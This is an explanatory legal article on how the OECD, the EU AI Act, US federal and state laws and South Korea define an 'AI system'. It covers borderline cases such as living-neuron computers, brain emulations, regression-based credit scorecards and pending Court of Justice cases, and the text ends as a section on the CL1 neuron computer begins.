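# What counts as an AI system in law: living computers, brain interfaces, brain emulations and people in the loop

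## How laws define an AI system

AI law consists of the statutes, treaties and official guidance that govern how organizations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Nearly all of them define "artificial intelligence" or "AI system", and their other provisions apply only to things that meet the definition. Legislatures and international bodies wrote the first of these definitions in 2018 and 2019. Most definitions now in force derive from one sentence that governments agreed on at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental forum.

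Lawmakers defined AI systems with software on silicon chips in mind. But laboratories have built simulations of a fly's brain, implants that turn brain signals into speech, and computers made of living human nerve cells, and some companies have sold services as AI while people quietly did part of the work. Whether a law's definition covers these depends on a few words, which differ from law to law.

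A definition decides whether a law applies, but rarely what the law requires. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, a trained spam filter and a trained program that ranks job applicants are both AI systems, but only the ranking program is "high-risk" and therefore subject to duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Duties also depend on whether a company built the system or only uses it, and on exemptions. The vast majority of AI systems carry no duties under the Act, according to the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the term.

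Falling outside the definition also matters less than it may seem, because product-safety, medical-device, privacy and negligence law can apply whether or not a system counts as AI. The system would avoid only the rules aimed at the particular ways AI goes wrong. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists these as bias, unpredictable behavior, poor accuracy or robustness, openness to attack, and opacity. A dish of nerve cells used for computing could have all of these faults.

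### The OECD definition, 2019 and 2023

OECD governments adopted their first definition of an AI system on 22 May 2019, in a Recommendation that carries political weight but is not legally binding. *Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, reproduces that definition and later ones based on it. The entries are part of *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for legislators from Aspen Digital, the technology program of a US think tank. The 2019 wording defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works toward "human-defined objectives" and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". A second sentence added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy, meaning some degree of independence from human involvement.

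In November 2023 the governments rewrote most of this definition, and the OECD published a reason for each edit. They replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones. An objective is explicit when a developer programs it directly, and implicit when it can only be inferred from rules or training. For example, a self-driving system may follow coded traffic rules that are meant to protect lives, even though no line of its code mentions that purpose. A chatbot such as ChatGPT gets its objectives partly from imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers.

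The OECD also changed its definition from a system that can "make" predictions, in 2019, to one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", in 2023. Its example of inference is a program that recognizes objects in pictures. The program passes the pixels through a neural network (a long chain of additions, multiplications and a few other operations) to produce a label.

The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it regards content as technically already a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real. In the sentence on autonomy, it added a mention of adaptiveness, the ability to keep changing after release. It also removed the words "designed to operate with varying levels", which a reader might have taken to describe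 a single system whose autonomy rises and falls.

The OECD's *What is AI?* sets out the main points of an explanatory memorandum that followed in 2024, two of which matter a good deal for unusual systems. First, "infers" covers the building phase, in which a model is derived from data or other inputs, as well as the moment when a finished system turns an input into an output. How a thing was built can therefore help to make it an AI system. Second, although the 2023 text no longer mentions humans, the OECD still holds that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development, even where the objectives are implicit and the engineer does not know what they are.

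The OECD describes a continuum and acknowledges that its definition does not draw a clear line. Its example is optical character recognition, software that reads printed text. The public once thought of this software as AI and mostly no longer does, though it uses standard AI methods. The OECD deliberately left liability out of the definition, and it expects legislators to add their own criteria when they apply the definition for a particular purpose.

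Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at the company Hugging Face and a contributor alongside Custis and colleagues, thinks the 2023 version of the OECD's definition is worse than its predecessor. Mitchell points out that outside machine learning, inferring is something a mind does, so readers may suppose that anything that infers must think. Mitchell also thinks the definition draws the boundary in the wrong place. Conventional weather forecasting, which runs sensor readings through equations from physics, seems to meet the definition in full. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not infer in Mitchell's view, and so would fall outside it. The OECD disagrees and credits Deep Blue's good moves to a "prodigious ability to reason" about how a game might unfold. Since a leading researcher and the OECD disagree about one of the best-known machines in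 AI, courts are unlikely to find living tissue easier to classify.

### Seven elements in the EU AI Act

EU legislators took over the OECD sentence with changes that look small. The full wording stands in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, and the Commission's guidelines divide it into seven elements:

1. *A machine-based system.* The system runs on machines, a word that takes in both hardware and software. The Commission extends it to quantum computers, and even to biological systems "so long as they provide computational capacity".
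2. *Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy.* Only a system that people work entirely by hand fails here. One that waits for a person to type in every input still passes, provided that it produces the output itself.
3. *That may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment.* Adaptiveness means learning in use, so that the same input can later give a different result. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after release can qualify.
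4. *For explicit or implicit objectives.* These are the system's internal goals, as distinct from the purpose for which a company markets it. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its paperwork.
5. *Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs.* The Commission calls this indispensable. It covers machine learning and also "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which the system reasons from facts and rules that experts encoded. Software that merely executes rules written by people falls outside, as do some simple statistical tools.
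6. *Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions.* The same output can move between these categories. A suggestion about whom to hire is a recommendation while a manager reviews it, and becomes a decision once the employer applies it automatically.
7. *That can influence physical or virtual environments.* A robot arm does the one and a change in a data flow does the other.

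A system does not have to show all seven elements throughout its life. The Commission distinguishes a building phase from a use phase and accepts that an element may be present in only one of them.

The EU definition includes autonomy, and the Commission treats it as a necessary condition. The OECD mentions autonomy only in a separate sentence, which says that AI systems vary in how much they have. The EU also kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels" of autonomy, which the OECD had just dropped as ambiguous. This makes little practical difference as long as the Commission requires so little independence, but a court that read "autonomy" more strictly could exclude systems in which a person does most of the work.

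The meaning of "infers" has also shifted. The OECD says the phrase "infer how to" refers *also* to the building phase. One paragraph of the Commission's guidelines drops the "also" and says the phrase should be understood as referring to the building phase, while another passage describes inference as the process of producing outputs in use. *Recital 12*, the legislators' own explanation, mentions both senses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy and adds that inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The difference doesn't matter for an ordinary trained model, which infers in both phases, but it might decide whether a copied brain counts as an AI system, because the brain's abilities came from a life and not from a training run.

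The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the Commission itself acknowledges, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Questions usually reach that court when a national judge, hearing a dispute over a fine for example, pauses the case and refers a point of EU law. Until the Court has ruled on a point, a company that follows the guidelines has a good argument, but the Court may still disagree. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and declines to list which systems it covers and which it excludes.

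### The wordings compared

US federal law contains two general definitions of AI. Congress enacted the older one in August 2018, in the defense budget law for fiscal year 2019. Dalton's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as a working tool for the Department of Defense, which needed a shared vocabulary and a basis for spending. The newer one comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and is in title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024).

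California's *AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024) adopted one definition for use across several of the state's codes. Texas wrote its own definition into the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. Outside the United States, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human-rights treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also define AI systems.

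| Text | What kind of thing | Objectives | What it must do | Autonomy and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "machine-based system" | "human-defined" | make predictions, recommendations or decisions | varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | infer how to generate outputs, including content | systems vary in both |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | infer how to generate outputs, including content | autonomy required, adaptiveness optional |
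| US defense act for 2019 | "artificial system", in one branch "developed in computer software, physical hardware, or other context"; also "a set of techniques" | no general condition | any one of five things, such as learning from experience or solving tasks that require human-like cognition | one branch covers work "without significant human oversight" |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "machine-based system" | "human-defined" | make predictions, recommendations or decisions; perceive environments, abstract them into models, use "model inference" | analysis "in an automated manner" |
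| California AB 2885, 2024 | "engineered or machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | infer how to generate outputs | varies in autonomy |
| Texas, 2025 | "any machine-based system" | "any explicit or implicit objective" | infer how to generate outputs, including content | not mentioned |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | infer how to generate outputs, including content | systems vary in both |
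| South Korea, in force 2026 (in translation) | human intellectual abilities realized by electronic means, and systems based on them | "given" objectives | infer outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions | varying levels of both |

A definition's structure matters as much as its vocabulary. The 2018 defense definition opens with "includes", so its five branches are examples, and something that fits none of them might still count. By contrast, the second sentence of the 2020 definition joins perceiving, abstracting and inferring with "and", which suggests that a system must do all three. The Texas definition does not mention autonomy, so a defendant there would gain little by arguing that a person stayed in control.

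### Words that will decide the hard cases

Most of these texts define an AI system as "machine-based", and it is unclear whether a living computer qualifies. When researchers grow nerve cells on a chip, the chip and the software around it are clearly machines, but the system as a whole may not be machine-based if the cells do the important part of the computing. The text of Article 3(1) doesn't settle this. The Commission considers such systems machine-based, but only in non-binding guidance.

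The term "machine-based" also causes problems for systems that include people. Christine Custis, a computer scientist, writes that it may be too limiting when a human in the loop completes the system, and notes that the people who label training data are overlooked. Custis prefers "engineered system", the term used in the international technical standard ISO/IEC 22989, which might cover human and machine components together.

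California's definition uses the phrase "engineered or machine-based", which appeared earlier in the AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, drawing on the OECD and on the ISO standard. Lawyers usually assume that each word in a statute adds meaning, so "engineered" ought to cover some things that are not machines. Tissue that a laboratory grew to order and wired to electrodes could plausibly qualify. An article in the National Law Review draws the opposite conclusion, that the phrase excludes biological organisms. The legislative record mildly supports this narrow reading. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's language as the OECD's "with minor changes", chosen for the sake of alignment, and an extension to living matter would probably not be called minor. But California's definition could exclude organisms and still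 cover devices that contain living cells.

The 2018 defense definition is the one that most easily covers unfamiliar materials. Its second branch covers an artificial system developed in software, in hardware "or other context", and it is hard to think of a material that those last words exclude. The main question is then whether the system is "artificial". This is unclear for nerve cells grown from stem cells, which people make but which divide and connect by themselves. Another branch covers systems "designed to think or act like a human", with neural networks as an example. A computer simulation of a human brain would fit that description better than most commercial AI does.

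The 2020 federal definition still includes the phrase "human-defined objectives", which fits a simulated brain less well. An upload, meaning a simulation of a particular person's brain, would presumably have that person's aims, which no developer would have set. Nathan Walker, who teaches AI ethics and law at Rutgers University, raises the same objection about ordinary software, noting that AI agents increasingly form their own goals within a task. A court could still apply the phrase by asking only whether a human set the overall task. That reading works for an agent told to book a flight, but much less well for an upload that nobody has given a task.

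The remaining cases depend on whether the system infers. Brain–computer interfaces, which link brain activity to a computer, often contain a decoder, software trained on recordings to turn nerve signals into words or movements. Such a decoder infers by any definition, while an implant that delivers the same electrical pulse on a fixed schedule does not. When a customer's question goes to a worker in another country who types the reply, the worker does the inferring and the system only carries the message.

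The word "electronic" in South Korea's definition has no equivalent in the other texts. Nerve cells signal electrically, but they do it by moving ions across membranes, so a natural reading of "electronic" would exclude the cells but include the amplifier that picks up their signals. Of the laws in the table, South Korea's gives a maker of living computers the best textual argument that it falls outside the law.

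### Four families and how drafters copy

Legal definitions of AI share much of their wording because drafters copy earlier ones. Aspen Digital sorts the definitions into four families, each based on one original definition, and finds that nearly every existing or proposed law that defines AI uses a definition from one of these families. The US defense definition of 2018 and the OECD's, both mentioned above, are two of the four originals.

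The third family of definitions starts with the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that Congress did not pass. It defines an "automated decision system" by the decisions it affects and says little about the technology. The Canadian federal government's definition similarly covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", whether or not it uses silicon or inference. When ChatGPT prompted a wave of redrafting, the 2019 bill's definition did not need to change. Colorado first used a definition from the OECD family but has since adopted one from this family.

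The fourth family of definitions, general-purpose AI, derives from the EU AI Act and covers models that can do many different tasks. Several of these definitions set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training.

Some drafters copy an earlier definition of AI almost word for word. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered "any machine-based system" that, "for any explicit or implicit objective", infers how to generate outputs, and Texas used nearly the same wording in 2025. Other drafters copy by reference. A U.S. Senate bill gives AI the meaning it has in the 2020 act and adds all five branches of the 2018 definition. The 2020 meaning is limited to "machine-based" systems, but the 2018 definition also includes systems developed in an "other context", which makes the "machine-based" limit almost redundant.

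When a law borrows a definition, it does not change automatically if the original does. Congress borrowed the OECD's definition in 2020. The OECD dropped the phrase "human-defined" in 2023, but it remains in federal law. By Walker's count, Presidents Biden and Trump used the 2020 definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. Walker also complains that the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a 2025 White House budget memorandum still refer to the 2018 defense definition.

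Definitions are also sometimes reused for purposes they were not written for. Dalton notes that the defense wording suited budgets and organization charts, where over-inclusion does little harm, but has worked badly in regulation. In California, AB 2885 introduced a definition to make the state's codes consistent. The next year, AB 316 used that definition in barring anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defense in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "engineered" in the definition may therefore determine whether a defendant can use that defense against someone injured by a biological computer.

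American courts will have more say over such questions because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Aspen Digital concludes that Congress must now get the wording right when it writes a law, and suggests that some laws would do better to regulate the harm and leave AI undefined.

### Providers, deployers and two exclusions

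Once something is an AI system under the EU Act, the next step is to determine who is responsible for it. A *provider* develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The provider doesn't have to charge for the system. It doesn't need a customer either, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. A company that builds a system purely for its own operations is therefore its provider. It will usually also be the *deployer*, which is whoever uses the system under its own authority.

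Two exclusions bear on borderline technology, which tends to begin in laboratories and among enthusiasts. Article 2(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts an AI system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which its maker "specifically developed" it and brought it into use. The words "specifically" and "sole" narrow the exemption considerably. Under Recital 25, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, any other AI system that researchers use remains subject to the Act. A general chatbot is therefore not exempt just because it is useful in a laboratory, but a nerve-cell rig that a university builds for its own experiments very probably is. A company that sells such rigs to universities also has a decent case for exemption, though offering the same product to game studios would weaken it.

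Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. This exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Act can apply to a trial of an experimental system on members of the public even before there is a product.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2(10) exempts them from a deployer's obligations. Someone who wears a brain-reading headband at home to help with meditation therefore has no obligations under the Act. The manufacturer is still a provider, with whatever duties apply to the product, and a hobbyist who releases a homemade system to others under their own name may also become a provider.

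### What applies now

Being an AI system in the EU has fewer legal consequences for now, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's heaviest duties. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of those duties were due. The dates below come from the amending regulation and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

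| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period in which older generative systems could leave their output unmarked |
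| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

In December 2026, the maker of an unusual system has to check it against the list of prohibited practices, tell people when they are dealing with an AI, mark synthetic content, and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. This last duty is weaker than in the original Act, which required companies to *ensure* a sufficient level of understanding.

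The amendments' recitals explain two changes to the Act's list of definitions: a narrower meaning of "safety component" and new terms for smaller companies. Neither concerns "AI system". However, legislators seem to expect the category to grow. The bodies that certify high-risk systems must now use a list of codes to state which technologies they can assess, and the last code covers emerging AI technologies that fit nowhere else, including agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own.

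A transitional rule benefits companies that enter the market early. High-risk systems already on the market when their rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit in the EU before the rules apply can keep selling identical units afterward without certifying them. It is easy to check whether two copies of software are identical, but no one has yet had to decide what "identical" means for a device whose living parts wire themselves differently in every unit and must be replaced when they die.

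## Statistics, spreadsheets and chess programs

Most borderline cases under the EU definition are ordinary software. Banks, insurers and shops have used such software for decades to estimate who will repay a loan or how many umbrellas to order, and few of the people who run it call it AI. Recital 12, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and programs that only execute rules written by people, but includes machine learning approaches "that learn from data how to achieve certain objectives". Much statistical software is simple and traditional but also learns from data, so the recital supports both excluding and including it.

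### The Commission's four exclusions

The European Commission tried to settle the matter in guidelines it published in February 2025 and adopted in final form that July. It accepts that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but says they may still fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their own output. It then describes four kinds of excluded software.

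*Basic data processing* is the easiest exclusion to recognize. The software follows explicit instructions and does not learn, reason or model at any stage. The Commission's examples include a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month, a standard spreadsheet, and a program that averages survey answers. Software that only describes data or tests hypotheses is also excluded. A sales dashboard that charts revenue by region falls outside the definition, as long as it does not recommend how to sell more. But common spreadsheet programs can also fit a trend line to a column of figures, so the exclusion can't cover every use of a spreadsheet.

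*Classical heuristics* are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when the exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax. It looks some moves ahead, assumes that each side will choose its best move, and rates the resulting positions with a formula that might give nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. The Commission excludes such a program because it needs no prior learning from data and may adapt poorly. Deep Blue chose its moves by a search of this general kind, so the Commission in effect agrees with Margaret Mitchell, who would exclude Deep Blue, rather than with the OECD.

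Yet the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make something an AI system, and minimax is a standard search method. The Commission also names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but sixteen paragraphs later it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

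Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, imagine software that decides asylum claims by logic alone. If it applies human-written rules directly, they consider it ordinary software, however complex. If it first works out *how* to decide a claim and then decides it, they consider it AI. They doubt that such AI exists, and the logicians they asked did not support the idea either.

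*Simple prediction* covers systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Examples include programs that forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, a share's price as its historical average, or a support desk's waiting times from the mean of past cases. The Commission concedes that these tools may technically count as machine learning and excludes them because of their performance. Analysts mostly use them as a baseline, to see whether a more elaborate model is worth building. A better reason to exclude them is that a program that predicts the same average for everybody cannot treat one person worse than another.

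*Mathematical optimization*, the search for values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible, causes most of the difficulty. The Commission excludes systems that improve optimization or that speed up established methods by approximating them. Its main example is a physics simulation. A weather forecast solves equations for the atmosphere, and some processes, such as turbulence and the behavior of cloud droplets, take a lot of computing. A trained model can approximate the results faster. The Commission reasons that the learned part makes the calculation more efficient and does not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way".

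In another example, a satellite operator uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. The reasoning fits this case less well, because the output affects who gets bandwidth. In both examples the trained component infers in the ordinary sense, and the exclusion depends on that component's supporting role. The exclusion would not cover a weather model that learned everything from past weather and had no physics equations to speed up.

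### A credit score worked out by hand

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Of these, 800 had never paid a bill late, and 40 of them defaulted. The other 200 had paid late at least once, and 50 of them defaulted. The lender wants to use these records to judge new applicants, and chooses *logistic regression*, one of the most common methods in statistics. It gives each applicant a score:

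z = b + w × x

Here x is 1 for an applicant who has paid late and 0 for one who has not. A second formula turns the score into a probability of default, which always lies between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The computer chooses the values of b and w that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. For these records, it finds b = −2.94 and w = 1.85. An applicant with a clean history scores −2.94, which gives a 5% chance of default. An applicant who has paid late scores −1.09, which gives a 25% chance. If the lender refuses everyone above 20%, late payers get no loan.

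The lender chose the 20% limit, but the program calculated the weight on late payment from the records. If only 20 of the 200 late payers had defaulted, the same program would have calculated w = 0.75 and a 10% chance of default, and the same applicant would have got the loan. Calculating the weight from the records is what recital 12 describes as deriving a model from data.

With a single yes-or-no question, the model only reproduces each group's default rate, which is close to the averages that the Commission excludes. Real scorecards combine many facts, such as income, existing debts and the number of open credit lines. Few past borrowers share the same combination, so a table of averages no longer works. Regression instead estimates how much each fact adds after accounting for the others. Lenders then usually convert these weights into points that staff can add up.

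A credit scorecard will carry the Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 if it meets the definition of an AI system, and none of them otherwise. Point 5(b) of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, confirm that this includes scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages, according to another law firm, William Fry. Annex III can't be used to decide whether a scorecard is an AI system, because it lists uses of "AI systems" without defining the term.

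### Two readings of paragraph 42

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines on the definition contains the exclusion for mathematical optimization. The Commission names "linear or logistic regression methods" among the established methods that a system might speed up or approximate. Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as a price, and logistic regression predicts a probability. Lawyers and officials have read the Commission's sentence in two ways.

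On the wide reading, all such regression is excluded. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, adopted this reading and expected large effects, since lenders and insurers often use regression to assess risk. The next sentence of paragraph 42 gives this reading some support, because logistic regression fits its description well. That sentence refers to "those models", which can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign that a system belongs in this group.

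On the narrow reading, the exclusion covers only software that makes regression or some other optimization method run faster. The grammar suggests this reading, since regression is the thing being accelerated in the sentence. The weather and satellite examples also concern machine learning that assists an older method. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human-rights organization, likewise places logistic regression within the definition.

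*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) calls the paragraph confusing on either reading. Fitting a regression is an optimization problem, because the computer minimizes a measure of error, but so is training a neural network. Ordinary regression does not accelerate or approximate any other method. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing", yet the Commission attributes that capacity to models that, in its view, do not go beyond such processing.

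The drafting history helps a little. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, had an annex of AI techniques that included general statistical methods. As Poretschkin recounts, a later compromise text from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, replaced the annex with recitals, one of which named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The final Act does not mention logistic regression. Legislators may have removed the reference because they wanted to exclude regression, or because they had stopped listing techniques.

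The narrow reading looks better to me on the text alone, and a court that began from recital 12 would probably reach it.

However, the Commission wrote the guidelines, and it kept the sentence in July 2025, months after lawyers had publicly interpreted it as excluding regression from the Act's scope.

Financial authorities have not agreed on an answer. The European Parliament repeated the sentence almost word for word in its November 2025 resolution, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector*, without saying which reading it meant. In the same month, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI's impact on banking*, for the European Central Bank (ECB), that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression is AI under the Act. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on AI counts regression analysis among the "AI methods" that banks use. Luxembourg's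 bankers' association, ABBL, wants legislators to exclude linear and logistic regression expressly, which would be unnecessary if paragraph 42 clearly excluded them.

The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) makes a more limited request. It asks for an express statement that these models are not *high-risk* when lenders use them on their own for credit scoring. The ECB argues that a small and stable set of parameters fully explains how the models work, that supervisors already examine them closely, and that the extra duties would cost banks a lot while reducing risk very little.

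The ECB is right that regression is easy to inspect. In the example above, anyone can see that the applicant lost the loan because of the weight of 1.85 on late payment. But the Act also addresses faults other than opacity, and a transparent model can still be biased. If a lender adds postcodes, an applicant will lose points for living in a poor district, even though the formula shows exactly how many. An exception in the high-risk list would at least rest on the real argument, which is transparency, rather than on the false claim that regression does not learn.

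### Two scorecards with the same accuracy

Poretschkin sorts systems into levels by how much the data determine. The last two columns show where each level would probably fall under the two readings of paragraph 42.

| Level | What the data decide | Example | All regression excluded | Only speed-ups excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules | Out | Out |
| 1 | The weights in a fixed formula | Logistic regression | Out | In |
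| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Regression with automatic choice of variables | Unclear | In |
| 3 | The structure of the rules | Decision tree | In | In |
| 4 | How to represent the input | Deep neural network | In | In |

To test the scheme, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same public set of 150,000 borrower records. For the first, a decision tree divided incomes and other figures into brackets by repeatedly splitting the records at whichever point best separated defaulters from the rest. An algorithm picked the most useful variables. For the second, a person set the brackets and picked the variables after studying tables of default rates. Both scorecards then used logistic regression to set the points.

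The two scorecards performed almost identically. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, the first scorecard rates the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time, and the second 85.0%. An applicant with two or more payments between 30 and 59 days late loses 28 points on one and 29 on the other. Yet the first scorecard is at level 3, because a system takes the level of its most data-driven part, and the second is at level 1. On the wide reading of paragraph 42, the Act would cover only the first.

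A lender could also move a scorecard from one side of the legal line to the other. In Poretschkin's view, an analyst who merges two similar brackets leaves the system at level 3, but one who discards the tree's brackets and sets new ones removes the tree's contribution. The tree's lowest income bracket ended at 3,332.50 a month, and the person's ended at 3,000. It is odd for the law to depend on this, particularly since the person chose the brackets by looking at the same data.

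### Old methods and modest performance

Two of the Commission's criteria work badly as tests. One is long use, which the Commission offers only as an indication. Decision trees have been standard since the 1980s, and the nearest-neighbor method, which classifies a case by its resemblance to earlier ones, is older still. Yet both are at level 3 in Poretschkin's scheme, where the data determine the structure and the case for calling a system AI is strong. The trained spam filter, which the Commission gives as an example of an AI system, is not new either. All methods grow older, so a definition that gave much weight to age would cover less each year even if the risks stayed the same.

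The other criterion is performance. Read literally, it excludes any system that a basic statistical rule could match. If logistic regression counts as a basic rule, the tree-based scorecard would be excluded, because logistic regression nearly matches it, and so might a neural network that did no better. To find out whether the law applied, a company would have to build a simple alternative to its product and choose a measure for comparing the two. Exempting a system for performing modestly is also strange, because poor accuracy is one of the things the Act is meant to prevent. The exclusion makes more sense if "basic" means little more than taking an average, as in all the Commission's examples.

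These criteria also give companies a reason to choose older methods. A lender may use a hand-built regression to avoid the high-risk duties, even where a newer model would predict defaults better. In Poretschkin's experiment, the loss of accuracy would be tiny, and applicants might gain from a model that staff can explain. With medical images or speech, where simple methods do much worse, the same incentive could do real harm.

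### How broad should the definition be?

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, raised the problem of incentives while the Act was still a draft. In the *Wired* essay "Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI", Bryson (2022) opposed proposals to limit the term to "complex" machine learning, or to reasoning that people ordinarily consider intelligent, because systems that needed oversight could then escape it. The Hertie School's summary, *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, quotes the essay's warning that a poor definition "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system. Or third." The summary connects this warning with overly broad definitions, but the incentive arises wherever legal duties depend on the technique a system uses.

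Bryson's case for a broad definition rests on the view that "AI is just software". In an interview with cur.at (2022) later that year, Bryson said the Act would show this to the world. If so, a regulator should care much more about what a product does to people and whether its maker followed good practice than about how sophisticated the method is. The final definition is narrower than the 2021 draft, but Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, still calls the Act "a rock-solid piece of legislation".

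Critics of the 2021 draft replied that it would have covered much conventional software. This is a real difficulty because, as Hermanns and colleagues observe, one could argue that every program ever written infers from a symbolic representation of its task. The law firm CMS thinks a broad definition is workable anyway. Its *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* points out that the Act then filters systems by risk, so a rudimentary system that endangers nobody faces minimal requirements.

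That answer works for chess programs and temperature averages, which would carry no serious duties even if they were AI systems. It works less well for simple tools with serious uses. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so if the definition covered all software, a small firm that sorted job applicants by exam grade in a spreadsheet would be using a high-risk system. The firm would have duties on human oversight and record-keeping that make little sense for a sorted column. Colorado has tried to avoid this by listing ordinary software that its law excludes.

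Complexity does not separate harmless tools from dangerous ones either. Hermanns and colleagues cite the legal scholar Krönke, who argues that the Act should cover complex rule-based systems because they can be as opaque as trained ones. A benefits calculator with thousands of interacting rules may be much harder for a claimant to challenge than a ten-line scorecard. Under recital 12, the Act probably does not cover the calculator, because people wrote all its rules, but it may well cover the scorecard.

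### No ruling so far

No court or regulator is known to have decided what counts as an AI system under Article 3(1). Two Bulgarian cases at the Court of Justice come closest. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) knew of no earlier case in any EU court that directly invoked the Act's substantive provisions.

The first began when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer replied that the company's automatic calculation of fees came under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. The national court sent 17 questions, printed in the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). They cover access to the algorithm and the source code, but not whether billing software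 meets the definition of an AI system. If the software only multiplies usage by a tariff, it executes rules that people wrote, and recital 12 would exclude it.

The second case is a dispute between two insurers in which a court-appointed expert used software to prepare a report. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), the software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The national court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is high-risk under the Annex III entry on the administration of justice. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, argues that the program is not high-risk on a literal reading, because the entry covers AI used by or for a judicial authority and an expert is not one. The Court of Justice could give that answer without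 deciding whether the simulator is an AI system.

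## Human nerve cells grown on a chip

Living human nerve cells do part of the calculating in the CL1, a computer from the Australian company Cortical Labs. The company calls it a "code deployable biological computer" and sells it as a device and as a cloud service, through which customers send programs to cells that the company looks after. A unit costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*.

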